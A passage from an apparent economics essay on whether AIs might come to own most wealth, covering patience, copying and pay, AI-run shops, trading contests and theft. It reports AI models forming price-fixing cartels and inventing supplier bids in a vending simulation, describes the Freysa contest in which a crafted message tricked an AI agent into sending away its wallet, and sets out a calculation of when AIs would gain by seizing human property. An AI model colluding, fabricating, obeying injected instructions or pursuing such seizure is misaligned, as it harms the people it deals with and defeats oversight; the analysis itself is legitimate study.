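The result can also fail when traders can't buy claims on some events. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that overoptimistic traders may push asset prices so high that it becomes rational for others to spend now and save less. The rational traders then lose their wealth to people with worse judgment. Real markets don't offer claims on every event, so patient and accurate traders only tend to win.

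### Why patient people don't already own everything

If patience determines who owns the most in the long run, the most patient families should by now own almost the whole world. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, tries to explain why they don't. He asks which values resources are used to serve. In a simple model, resources serving values focused mostly on the future would all be invested, and the share serving other values would gradually shrink.

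Christiano gives several reasons why this hasn't happened. Heirs often don't share their parents' values. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers as wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. And every owner dies, so each fortune passes to new managers with slightly different aims.

He expects machine intelligence to weaken all these obstacles. An owner could choose the values of new machines directly. Someone who owned 1% of all resources would also own about 1% of the machines, and so would collect 1% of labour income. A machine manager could have exactly its predecessor's values, and copies of it could stay in charge indefinitely. If AIs gained fair political representation, there would be no particular reason for redistribution to work against their values.

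Christiano finds this plausible but far from certain. The argument applies to anyone with patient values, so a human family with loyal AI managers could benefit as much as an AI with its own goals. But he worries that the transition might also shift a large share of all influence to machines with alien values, and that the new distribution might last.

The best evidence that patience leads to wealth among people living today comes from Denmark. Epper and colleagues invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen as children to take part in an online experiment for real money, and 3,620 completed it in February 2015. The main measure of patience used five choices. In each, participants decided how many of ten 100-point blocks to receive in 8 weeks and how many in 16. Deferred blocks earned interest of between 5% and 25%. The researchers considered participants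 more patient if they deferred more blocks over the five choices.

The researchers then matched these results to official records of each person's wealth from 2001 to 2015. Throughout that period, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient third of people their own age. People with the highest patience score had an expected rank 11.4 percentiles above those with the lowest, or 8.5 after the researchers controlled for education, income, school grades, parental wealth and other characteristics. Before these controls, the difference in wealth between the highest and lowest scores was 215,000 Danish kroner, or about 33,000 dollars.

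Another survey asked 2,548 Danes about their patience when they were 18 to 21, and their answers predicted their wealth some 30 years later. This suggests that the link between patience and wealth isn't just a result of wealth making people patient. The link also disappeared among people with less than a month's income in cash or similar assets. The theory predicts this, because impatient people who can't borrow have no more wealth to run down.

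However, patience explained only about 1% of the variation in people's wealth ranks. Percentile ranks also can't show whether patient people's share of total wealth keeps growing, as it does in Becker's model. The study supports the claim that patient people save more, but gives little reason to think that human patience alone would concentrate nearly all wealth within a few generations.

The discount rates in the experiment are also too high to use in a forecast. Participants' choices implied average rates of between 39% and 51% a year. An immortal saver with logarithmic utility and a discount rate that high would spend two-fifths or more of their wealth every year, which ordinary savers plainly don't do. The experiment is much better for ranking people by patience than for measuring the rate at which they save.

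### Reasons to expect patient AIs

Ageing gives people a reason to spend sooner. Someone who faces a 1% chance of dying each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards should add a percentage point to their discount rate. An AI with secure backups wouldn't risk dying of old age. It would have less reason to save in one respect, because it wouldn't need to fund a retirement, but it could continue one savings plan for centuries without depending on heirs.

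Even if most AIs were impatient, a few savers could come to own most AI wealth. Suppose AIs that spend 10% of their assets each year hold 99% of AI-owned wealth, and AIs that spend 0.5% hold the rest. With equal returns, the savers would own half of all AI wealth after 48 years. AIs as a group would then be spending about 5% of their wealth each year, down from about 10%, even though no AI had changed its habits.

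Companies that keep more money are also more likely to survive, according to work by Dutta and Radner that Blume and Easley describe. In that work, a firm's owners decide how much profit to withdraw. Owners who want the largest expected dividends limit how much money stays in the firm, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) similarly argues that an automated investment fund that took no fees would have an advantage over human managers, who take large ones, even if it picked investments no better.

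Selection can favour thrift only if some AIs are already thrifty and keep what they save. If owners collect every dollar at the end of the year, a thrifty AI ends up with no more than a wasteful one. Selection would also favour the patient human dynasties that Trammell and Patel describe.

Owners might also want AIs to be patient negotiators. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that people often do better by sending a representative who is less desperate to reach a deal, and that designers could in theory choose an AI's preferences for this purpose. In the standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns making offers, and the less patient one loses more from delay. If their discount rates are 0.5% and 3% and the waits between offers are very short, the more patient party gets 86% of the amount being divided. Patience could therefore raise an AI's income as well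 as its savings, but only if the AI bargained for itself and not for its owner.

### Reasons to doubt it

Fast thinking could make an AI extremely impatient in calendar time. Suppose an AI thinks 100 times faster than a person and discounts the future at a continuous rate of 1% per subjective year (a year as the AI experiences it). It experiences 100 subjective years per calendar year, so its discount rate is 100% per calendar year. With logarithmic utility and a 5% annual return, it would have only about 39% of its wealth left after one calendar year. To match a person who discounts at 3% a year, it would have to discount at only 0.03% per subjective year.

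Thinking quickly would make an AI less patient only if it cared about time as it experiences it. An AI that wanted a forest to exist in 2100 would have no reason to discount that goal more heavily because it thought quickly. An AI that disliked waiting could pause itself while its investments grew, if it trusted someone to look after them and switch it back on.

Replacement is a more immediate problem. Developers now release new models within months of the last ones. If an AI faced a constant risk of replacement, with an average of one year left, and cared nothing about what came after, it would add 100 percentage points to its yearly discount rate. It would have even less reason to save than Ramsey's mortals, who spend everything before they die. An AI whose successor had the same goals and inherited its assets would lose nothing by being replaced. But developers often change how a new model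 behaves, and today the assets would belong to the developer or the user anyway.

Training might also produce AIs with no wish to save. An AI that wants only to finish the task in front of it has no use for wealth afterwards, so its rate of time preference hardly matters. Hadfield and Koh point out that modern training leaves developers unsure what an AI is trying to achieve. They also mention that an AI might change its own preferences to serve its present goals better. An AI that saves could make itself more patient this way, but people might change its preferences first.

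These objections are strong against the idea that AIs in general will be patient, but weaker against the idea that a few will be, because selection requires only a few long-lived AIs with secure property and long-term goals. No such AIs are known to exist yet, so a discount rate of 0.5% for AIs is an assumption rather than an estimate.

### What experiments on language models measure

Researchers have begun to give language models choices like those psychologists give people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model must pick between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. If the choices follow a stable pattern, researchers can fit a discount function to them, which shows how much value a reward loses with delay. The paper says researchers should also check whether the function stays the same in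 different contexts and compare it with human choices. It also says that AI choices might follow a different kind of function.

Many models fail the first of these tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of about 25, 55 and 85 dollars with various delays and premiums for waiting. A consistent chooser would accept the later payment more often as the premium rose or the wait grew shorter. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, showed no such steady pattern, so no single discount rate describes their choices. Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B often had weaker or less regular patterns than the Llama models. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

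Hadfield and Koh report that researchers disagree about whether these systems have more general preferences. One group found that language models can behave like the rational agents in economics textbooks, including in choices over time. Another group disputed that the models' preferences are stable enough to fit this description.

A model that chooses consistently for a user could still choose quite differently with its own money. *EconEvals* (2025) tells a model that it is choosing for a user, who can have 100 dollars now or another sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. If the answers are consistent enough, the researchers calculate the interest rate they imply. A separate test of competence gives the model the interest rate that the user wants it to apply, but the main test leaves that judgment to the model, so it measures what the model thinks is good for the user.

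*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation of one such answer. The model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment, which fell in steps from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it knew its answer, it replied that it had no personal preferences, sense of time or use for money. It said it had recognised a standard experiment and estimated where a typical human would switch. Models can be wrong about their own behaviour, but imitation plausibly explains many of these results, because the text that models learn from is full of human experiments.

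The Danish participants received real money, and the researchers could check their choices against 15 years of wealth records. Language models in these tests usually receive nothing and have no savings to check. A more informative experiment would give AIs budgets that carried over between tasks, earned interest and could be spent on something the AIs consistently tried to get. Researchers could then see whether the AIs saved, and whether they still did when the wait was long or when they expected a new version to replace them. Even with the Danish data, researchers couldn't derive realistic saving rates from small choices, so a rate based on a few typed answers from a language model can't support a forecast over centuries.

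### Matching patient AIs with trusts and endowments

People can keep up with AIs without becoming more patient by putting money into a trust or an endowment with rules that limit how much anyone may spend each year. A trust that spent 0.5% of its assets a year would grow at the same rate as the AIs' wealth in the earlier example, if it earned the same return.

The most patient human owners could affect the long-run result far more than the average person does, even if they hold only a small part of human wealth. Suppose AIs again start with 1% of all wealth, and people put a tenth of theirs into such trusts and spend 3% of the rest each year. The rest gradually shrinks relative to both the trusts and the AIs. But the trusts start with almost ten times as much as the AIs and keep that ratio, so the AI share levels off at about 9%. If people put only 1% of their wealth into trusts, the AI share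 approaches about 50%.

People alive at the start would receive less. A trust with a million dollars would pay out 5,000 dollars in its first year, while a family that spent 3% of the same fortune would spend 30,000. The trust's payments would catch up after about 72 years. People who needed the money to live on couldn't choose the trust, and most of those who could would already be rich.

Existing institutions usually spend more than this. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, so a typical foundation would fall behind the AIs even faster than people who spent 3%. Many legal systems also limit how long a private trust can last. Lawmakers could relax these rules, but they would face the same objection as Hanson's conditional bequests, that the dead shouldn't control the living.

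Christiano's reasons why patient values haven't taken over also apply to trusts, so some trusts would fail. Suppose one trust in five fails in each 30-year generation and its beneficiaries spend the money. If a tenth of human wealth starts in such trusts, AIs that never fail in this way would take about 313 years to own half of all wealth, compared with 184 years without any trusts.

An AI trustee could follow the founder's instructions for much longer than a series of human trustees could. The fund would remain human wealth only while its beneficiaries, or a court acting for them, could make the trustee spend it on them.

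## Whether higher productivity would make AIs rich

Hanson's second condition is productivity. Pay depends on how easily a worker can be replaced as well as on how much it produces. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic faster than any accountant but costs only a few dollars. An AI that did far more work per hour than a person would therefore not necessarily earn far more, though if it did, it could save a lot without being especially patient.

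### How copying drives pay down

Invented numbers can illustrate Hanson's argument that AIs would earn little. Suppose an AI owns itself, produces 10 dollars' worth of work an hour and costs 1 dollar an hour to run. If it is paid the full 10 dollars, it keeps 9. A second copy would still gain by doing the same work for 9 dollars, and a third by doing it for 8. Making more copies remains profitable until competition brings pay close to 1 dollar.

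The AIs' work is still valuable, but others receive the surplus. Customers get some of it, because a translation that used to cost 10 dollars might now cost 1. The rest goes to the owners of whatever the AIs need and can't copy, such as land, energy and patents.

Suppose the price of the AIs' output stays the same, so customers gain nothing, and a resource in fixed supply takes 30% of the value of that output. With *n* copies at work, each copy's hourly pay is

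$$10\,n^{-0.3}$$

| Copies | Hourly pay per copy | Left over for all copies after running costs, per hour | Income of the resource's owner, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $9 | $4 |
| 10 | $5.01 | $40 | $21 |
| 100 | $2.51 | $151 | $108 |
| 656 | $1.43 | $281 | $402 |
| 2,154 | $1.00 | $0 | $923 |

The AIs' combined surplus rises at first, then falls to zero as copying continues. Doubling every copy's productivity would not raise pay in the long run. There would be about ten times as many copies, each still earning 1 dollar an hour, and the resource's owner would be about ten times richer.

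The surplus can also disappear without a fall in pay. If there aren't enough chips for more copies, the AIs will compete for the existing chips until renting them costs most of the 10 dollars. Each AI then earns a high wage but has almost nothing left after paying rent.

Self-ownership is worth only what an AI earns above its running costs. The first copy, working around the clock, would have about 79,000 dollars left over each year. At a 5% rate of return, the right to that income forever would be worth almost 1.6 million dollars. If copying eliminated the surplus after a year, the right would be worth less than 79,000 dollars.

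Hanson concludes in his Quillette essay that leaving AIs free would cost people little, and might cost nothing if free AIs worked harder. He thinks people could live well by owning other assets, without owning AIs as slaves.

Yet in the same essay Hanson lists higher productivity as a reason AIs' wealth might grow relative to people's. The two claims conflict if productivity means only doing more work per hour, since copying removes the gain. They are compatible if AIs earn a surplus before copying removes it, or if some AIs are productive in ways that others can't copy. Hanson doesn't say which he has in mind.

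### When productive AIs could still get rich

An AI that controlled its own copying could stop making copies before the surplus disappeared. In the table, the total surplus is largest at 656 copies, which together could save 281 dollars an hour for as long as nobody else made a model as good.

A rival model would limit what they could charge, though a small lead would still be valuable. If the next-best model could do the same work for 1.20 dollars an hour, the leader could charge just under that and run about 1,170 copies, leaving about 235 dollars an hour. But the leader would lose this income once a rival caught up. Developers control the copying today, so they collect any surplus themselves.

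The copies would also have to keep to the limit. Each could gain by secretly making one more, which would earn $1.43 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run. Copies that shared a goal might not do this, and even unrelated AIs might cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence of the same behaviour in real markets. They also note that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code, so each could decide whether to cooperate based on the other's code.

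Hadfield and Koh give another reason to doubt that competition will always push AIs' pay down to their running costs. As a firm's AI agents work, they generate data that can improve them, and the firm can copy each improvement to all its agents. If this makes extra output cheaper as the firm grows, the largest firm may outgrow its rivals until it has little competition. The profits would then go to the firm's owners rather than to the AI agents.

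Owning hardware would also help. Suppose chip rental accounts for 80 cents of the AI's 1-dollar hourly running cost. An AI that owned its chips would keep those 80 cents even after its pay had fallen to subsistence. It would have to buy the chips, which is easiest while copies are scarce. With 9 dollars an hour left over, it could buy a 30,000-dollar server in about 139 days. If the server lost 30% of its value each year, as Albrecht assumes for AI hardware, it would lose 9,000 dollars in value in the first year and bring in about 7,000 dollars in rent. The AI would therefore lose money on the server unless rents rose or hardware kept its value for longer.

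An AI could also start a business, though having copies would be a disadvantage. A person who notices a gap in the market may have it to themselves for years. If a million copies of one model see the same information, many of them will probably notice the same gap. An AI founder would therefore need something the other copies lacked, such as private data, a trusted brand or a long-term contract with a supplier.

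Unlike higher productivity, better investing would raise the return on everything an AI already owns. But people could hire the same AIs as advisers, so AIs would earn higher returns than people only if they had some advantage they didn't sell.

### Korinek's machines that absorb resources

AIs can take up a growing part of the economy without saving anything. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, Korinek treats people and the machines he calls "artificially intelligent agents" as the same kind of economic participant. Both pursue goals, supply labour and use up scarce resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves.

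Korinek's current examples are large technology companies such as Google and Facebook. They use software and data to do things no person could, and they spend much of what they earn on improving themselves. Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Korinek estimated that this machine economy had grown by at least 10% a year over the previous decade, while the human economy had barely grown. The price of everything the machine economy needed, including specialised workers, was rising.

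If a sector with 1% of output grew at 10% a year and the rest of the economy didn't grow at all, that sector would produce half of all output after 48 years. But shareholders own the companies and the server farms, so a larger share of output doesn't by itself make AIs rich. Counting a technology company as an artificially intelligent agent shows where resources go, but not who can spend the profits.

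Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider two ways this trend might continue. In one, the richest people use technology to make themselves superhumanly intelligent and effectively become a separate species. In the other, autonomous machines run an economy that doesn't need people at all. Either group would be so much more productive than ordinary people that it could acquire a growing share of scarce resources. Korinek fears that most people would eventually be unable to afford what they need to survive.

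Even if the subsistence argument is right and AIs don't get rich, productive AIs could make life harder for people without assets and leave nearly all wealth with the people who own land and power stations. In the earlier example, the AIs end up saving nothing, but their combined spending on running costs rises from 1 dollar an hour to 2,154. If most of that spending is on electricity, people will face much higher electricity prices.

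### How much returns differ between people

The best evidence that some investors do better than others for long periods comes from Norway, where the government taxes wealth and keeps detailed records of it. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of tax records for the whole population. People's average returns on their net worth varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. Returns were 18 points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th before tax, and 10 points higher after tax.

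People who earned high returns in one year tended to earn them in others, partly because some people consistently took more risk or had more to invest. But returns differed even among people with the same kinds of assets, and researchers concluded that financial knowledge and talent for business also mattered. Children's returns were correlated with their parents'.

These figures don't show that good investing alone could give AIs a lasting advantage of ten points or more. Interest on debts lowers returns on net worth, so heavily indebted people can have very low returns. Some people with high returns run their own firms, so part of their return is payment for their work. If greater wealth itself improves returns, an AI with little money would start at a disadvantage.

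The study makes it harder to assume that everyone will earn the same return once good advice is widely available. Norwegians could already buy index funds, yet their returns differed for years. People might likewise ignore good AI advisers or give them too little freedom to act.

### AIs in charge of real shops

AIs have run small businesses in several trials. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of the company's language model Claude ran a self-service shop in the San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, acted as the wholesaler and charged an hourly fee for physical work.

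The shop lost money. When a customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they made up almost all of its customers. The largest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and priced below cost.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models ran the shop with better tools. They could always see what they had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company added a second AI as chief executive, but this AI approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused.

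Staff still had to deliver the goods and rescue the AIs from customers' tricks. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock. However productive an AI is, it won't stay rich if people can easily persuade it to give its money away.

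The customers in these trials were also unusual. Andon Labs' seven vending machines were all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People there might buy things because an AI was selling them, and might enjoy trying to cheat it.

Andon Labs tried something harder in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000 with instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and interviewed staff. The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, reports that the rent was $7,500 a month and that Luna calculated the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even.

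Luna predicted that it would be profitable within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported in August that the shop still hadn't made a profit. Luna had also forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. It recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy.

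By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a loss of about $8,000 a month, which was slightly more than the rent. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. A clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that had a checklist.

Another AI manager, Mona, used Google's Gemini to run a café in Stockholm and did no better at first. The café opened in mid-April and had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods by May, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of its budget remained. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* explains that much of the budget, which had been over $21,000, went on setting up. Mona also spent some of the money unwisely, ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according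 to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

Many shops run by people also lose money in their first few months, so these losses don't prove that the AIs were worse than human managers. A fairer test would give a person the same money and a similar site. The trials show that in 2026 these AIs couldn't yet earn enough from an ordinary shop to cover their own running costs, even with human help.

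Luna legally owns nothing, although it told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff, so even if the shop became very profitable, it would add to human wealth.

### A simulated year of vending machines

AIs have done better in simulations. Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench 2, in which an AI runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The AI has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and pay daily fees, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some deliveries never arrive. The score is the AI's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

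Each AI starts with 500 dollars. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over 8,000 dollars on average, and Gemini 3 Pro with just under 5,500, according to Futurism. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 11,182 dollars, the highest score so far according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars, more than five times that record.

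Turning 500 dollars into 11,182 in a year is a 22-fold increase. If AI-owned wealth grew that fast while human wealth stayed the same, AIs would go from owning 0.1% of all wealth to owning half in a little over two years. But the machine can sell only so much, so an AI that started with 5,000 dollars probably wouldn't end with 112,000. Most of the profit is better understood as pay for a year of managing the machine than as a return on the 500 dollars.

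Copying would put this pay at risk too. The simulated profit is about 29 dollars a day. If many equally good AIs wanted the same spot, the building's owner could raise the daily fee until the AI kept almost none of that profit.

Competition has already reduced profits in a version of the test where several AIs run machines at the same location. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's profit was about 40% lower than its average when it ran a machine alone, although one round is too little to measure the effect precisely.

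Some of the AIs tried to limit competition. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, and Opus 5 also colluded with its rivals. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting its record. Claude Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, fixed prices less often and made less money than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

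The high scores may therefore exaggerate what an AI could earn lawfully. Real suppliers can refuse to deal with a buyer who lies to them, and governments can fine companies that fix prices. But the cartels suggest that competing AIs won't necessarily push each other's pay down to subsistence, contrary to Hanson's assumption.

### Trading contests

A 2025 trading contest comes closer to measuring returns on wealth. In Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, six language models received the same instructions and each traded cryptocurrencies with 10,000 dollars for just over two weeks. Nof1 says in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it wanted to know whether a language model could trade systematically with little guidance and no special training.

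Two made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The language models in Nof1's crypto trading contest lost about 30% of their money on average. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the worst loss at 63%. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Benzinga (*ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*) that language models don't handle series of numbers very well, and that the contest gave them nothing else. He planned another round with better instructions and more statistical rigour.

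In the next season, which ended in December 2025, Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% in two weeks. It made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). Most of the others lost money. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the two models that had made money in the first season, had 5,953 and 5,940 dollars shortly after the official end, according to Aigazine. If their earlier success came from skill, it lasted less than a month, whereas some Norwegians earned high returns for years.

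Two weeks is too short to tell skill from luck. Suppose a trader has an advantage of 10 percentage points a year, and the account's value swings by about 60% in a typical year, which is plausible for cryptocurrency. In two weeks, the advantage would add about 0.4 points, while chance would commonly move the result by 12 points in either direction. Grok's 12% gain is about what an unskilled trader could get with ordinary luck. Seeing the advantage clearly would take about 144 years of results from a single account, though many accounts making different kinds of trades could show it sooner.

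Newer models may trade better than any of these did. But a profitable strategy would still be harder to use with more money, because large orders move prices against the trader and rivals learn to copy trades that work.

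## Whose wealth is safer from theft and seizure

The AI shopkeepers and traders lost money through bad decisions, but a rich AI could also have its money taken. Hanson's third condition is that AIs might be better protected from theft than people are, which would lower *l*, the fraction of its wealth that a group loses each year. Ordinary theft barely affects that fraction for people today, but a mass seizure, by force or by a change of law, could take nearly everything a group owns within a year. Whether the rise of AI wealth stays peaceful depends on whether such a seizure happens.

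### How much people lose

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 26% more than the year before and about five times as much as in 2020. People over 60 lost the most:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
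| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,300 |

Another 219,000 complainants gave no age. AARP (2026), which campaigns for older Americans, notes that losses among people over 60 rose by about 60% in a year. Older people also tend to own more, so the figures don't show that they lose a larger fraction of what they have. But the figures are a reason for caution about Hanson's hope that people will live like comfortable retirees, because people who live on savings are already the most profitable targets.

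American households have a net worth of roughly $180 trillion, so the reported losses equal about 0.012% of household wealth. Many victims never tell the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America tries to account for this in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, and its estimate equals about 0.08% of household wealth. If AIs lost nothing to theft and matched people in every other way, their wealth would grow about 0.08 percentage points a year faster. AIs that started with 0.1% of all wealth would then need more than 8,000 years to reach half.

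The loss rate could rise. If losses kept growing by 26% a year while household wealth grew by 5%, the higher estimate of annual losses would reach 1% of household wealth in about 14 years. Even if people lost one percentage point more of their wealth each year than AIs did, AIs would take about 690 years to go from owning 0.1% of all wealth to owning half.

Theft adds to AI-owned wealth only if an AI keeps what it steals, and most stolen money also passes from one person to another. The FBI says organised criminals in Southeast Asia are behind much of the investment fraud that involves cryptocurrency. Their gains offset their victims' losses, so total human wealth doesn't fall. The FBI also received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, but it describes AI as a tool that criminals use to write messages or imitate voices.

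### Whether AIs would lose less

Criminals mostly get money by deceiving people, not by breaking into their accounts. Fraud made up almost 85% of the losses victims reported to the FBI. They reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $19 million to malicious software.

An AI could resist some of these tricks better than a person. It could watch its accounts day and night and check every payment against its records. Romance scams cost victims $929 million, but an AI wouldn't fall for one out of loneliness. It could keep its private keys in a device that approves payments without revealing the keys. And if it kept good backups, it would have little reason to pay a ransom for its own data.

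But an AI reads messages from strangers as part of its work, and some may contain instructions that change what it does. In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had orders never to send the money to anyone. Its makers invited people to pay for a chance to talk it into sending the money. The first 481 messages failed. In the next one, a participant told Freysa that its command for sending money was really for receiving it, then offered a contribution. Freysa sent away the whole balance, about $47,000.

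This was a contest, not a theft, but it shows why resisting most attempts to take its money isn't enough for an AI. If each message has a 1 in 500 chance of working, a wallet has only about a 2% chance of surviving 2,000 of them. Designers can reduce the danger by capping each payment or requiring a second approval. But if a person enforces the cap, the AI has less control over the money, and less of it counts as AI-owned wealth.

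AIs are also easier to rob because they can be copied. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run a private copy and test messages on it until one gets it to hand over wealth. The thief can then send only that message to the real AI. If many rich AIs run the same model, the same message may work on all of them. If people took 2.5% of AIs' wealth this way each year, the losses would cancel the AIs' whole patience advantage in the earlier example.

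Under current law, an AI also can't sue a thief, and its owner can lawfully take everything it holds. Human wealth is therefore much safer than anything an AI holds, so Hanson's third condition is false for now. AIs would need secure legal rights before better passwords could make much difference.

### Confiscation by people

A right to own property would protect AIs only while governments respected it. A reader of *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, asked whether people would have a strong incentive to confiscate AIs' wealth by law once it became large. Another reader replied with Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade and added that blockchains can make property hard to confiscate.

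But blockchains protect only some kinds of wealth. A government that can't get into a wallet can still seize a server or a piece of land, and most of what a rich AI would want to buy also has a physical location.

Guive Assadi, who proposes giving AIs property rights, expects that people would also lose the right to own AIs, just as nobody may now own slaves. In Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, on the podcast AXRP, Assadi suggests a compromise in which the company that trains an AI keeps part of the AI's earnings. He also thinks the rights would encourage companies to train AIs that freely choose to repay them. An AI that handed over nearly all its wages would own little, even with property rights.

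Filan asked why anyone would need this system if companies could make AIs so cooperative. Assadi answered that later AIs may drift from the values of the first ones. By then, he wants a legal system in place that protects people even from AIs that don't care about them.

### The fear of being next

Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. He argues that AIs with property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. Owners respect each other's claims because they expect others to respect theirs. If a group of AIs robbed all humans, every other owner would have reason to fear being robbed next. Even AIs that felt safe would be worse off, because their frightened trading partners would work and invest less.

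Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't, partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that seizing Alaska's wealth would damage trust in property everywhere else.

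A simple calculation shows how much damage it would take to deter AIs. Let *s* be the human share of all wealth, and suppose that seizing everything people own destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth, including the AIs' own. Before the seizure, AIs hold 1 − *s* of the original total. Afterwards they hold 1 − *d* of it. They come out ahead only if

$$d < s$$

If people own 90% of the world's wealth, AIs would gain by seizing it unless the seizure destroyed at least 90% of all wealth. If people own 5%, destroying 6% would be enough to leave the AIs worse off. Similarly, the other US states would lose overall by seizing Alaska's wealth if doing so reduced the country's wealth by more than about half a percent.

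People might therefore be in most danger when AIs have become powerful but still own little. Giving AIs property early would reduce their temptation to take it from people. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property in any case, so on his view people would become safer as their share shrank. But this holds only if robbing people would frighten everyone else, which Filan doubts.

### Whether useful AIs would feel threatened

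In the interview, Filan imagined a world in which people do nothing useful. AIs could then limit their theft to owners who produce nothing, and any AI with a job would know that its own wealth was safe.

Assadi replied that every AI might one day become obsolete. An AI with savings would then be in the same position as people, so it wouldn't want to have helped set a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful. AIs might also want to retire, though Assadi doesn't rely on this. If developers could keep AIs from becoming obsolete by upgrading them forever, he thinks people might be able to upgrade themselves too.

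Filan then supposed that one group of AIs did 60% of the work and could never become obsolete, while weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on people by striking or demanding higher pay. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Conquest may therefore tempt AIs more than it tempts countries, because conquerors of land can't use it to copy themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first. He also expects simple jobs to keep needing small, cheap models, so the stronger AIs would have to replace the ones they killed.

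By this argument, people are better protected if there are many kinds of AI, each worried about the next, than if a few kinds do everything. The argument also depends on AIs caring about their own future property, and an AI focused only on its current task wouldn't care about that.

### Three alternatives to property for everyone

Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace the present one: a single AI owns everything, only AIs with superhuman skill at coordination keep their rights, or only AIs keep their rights.

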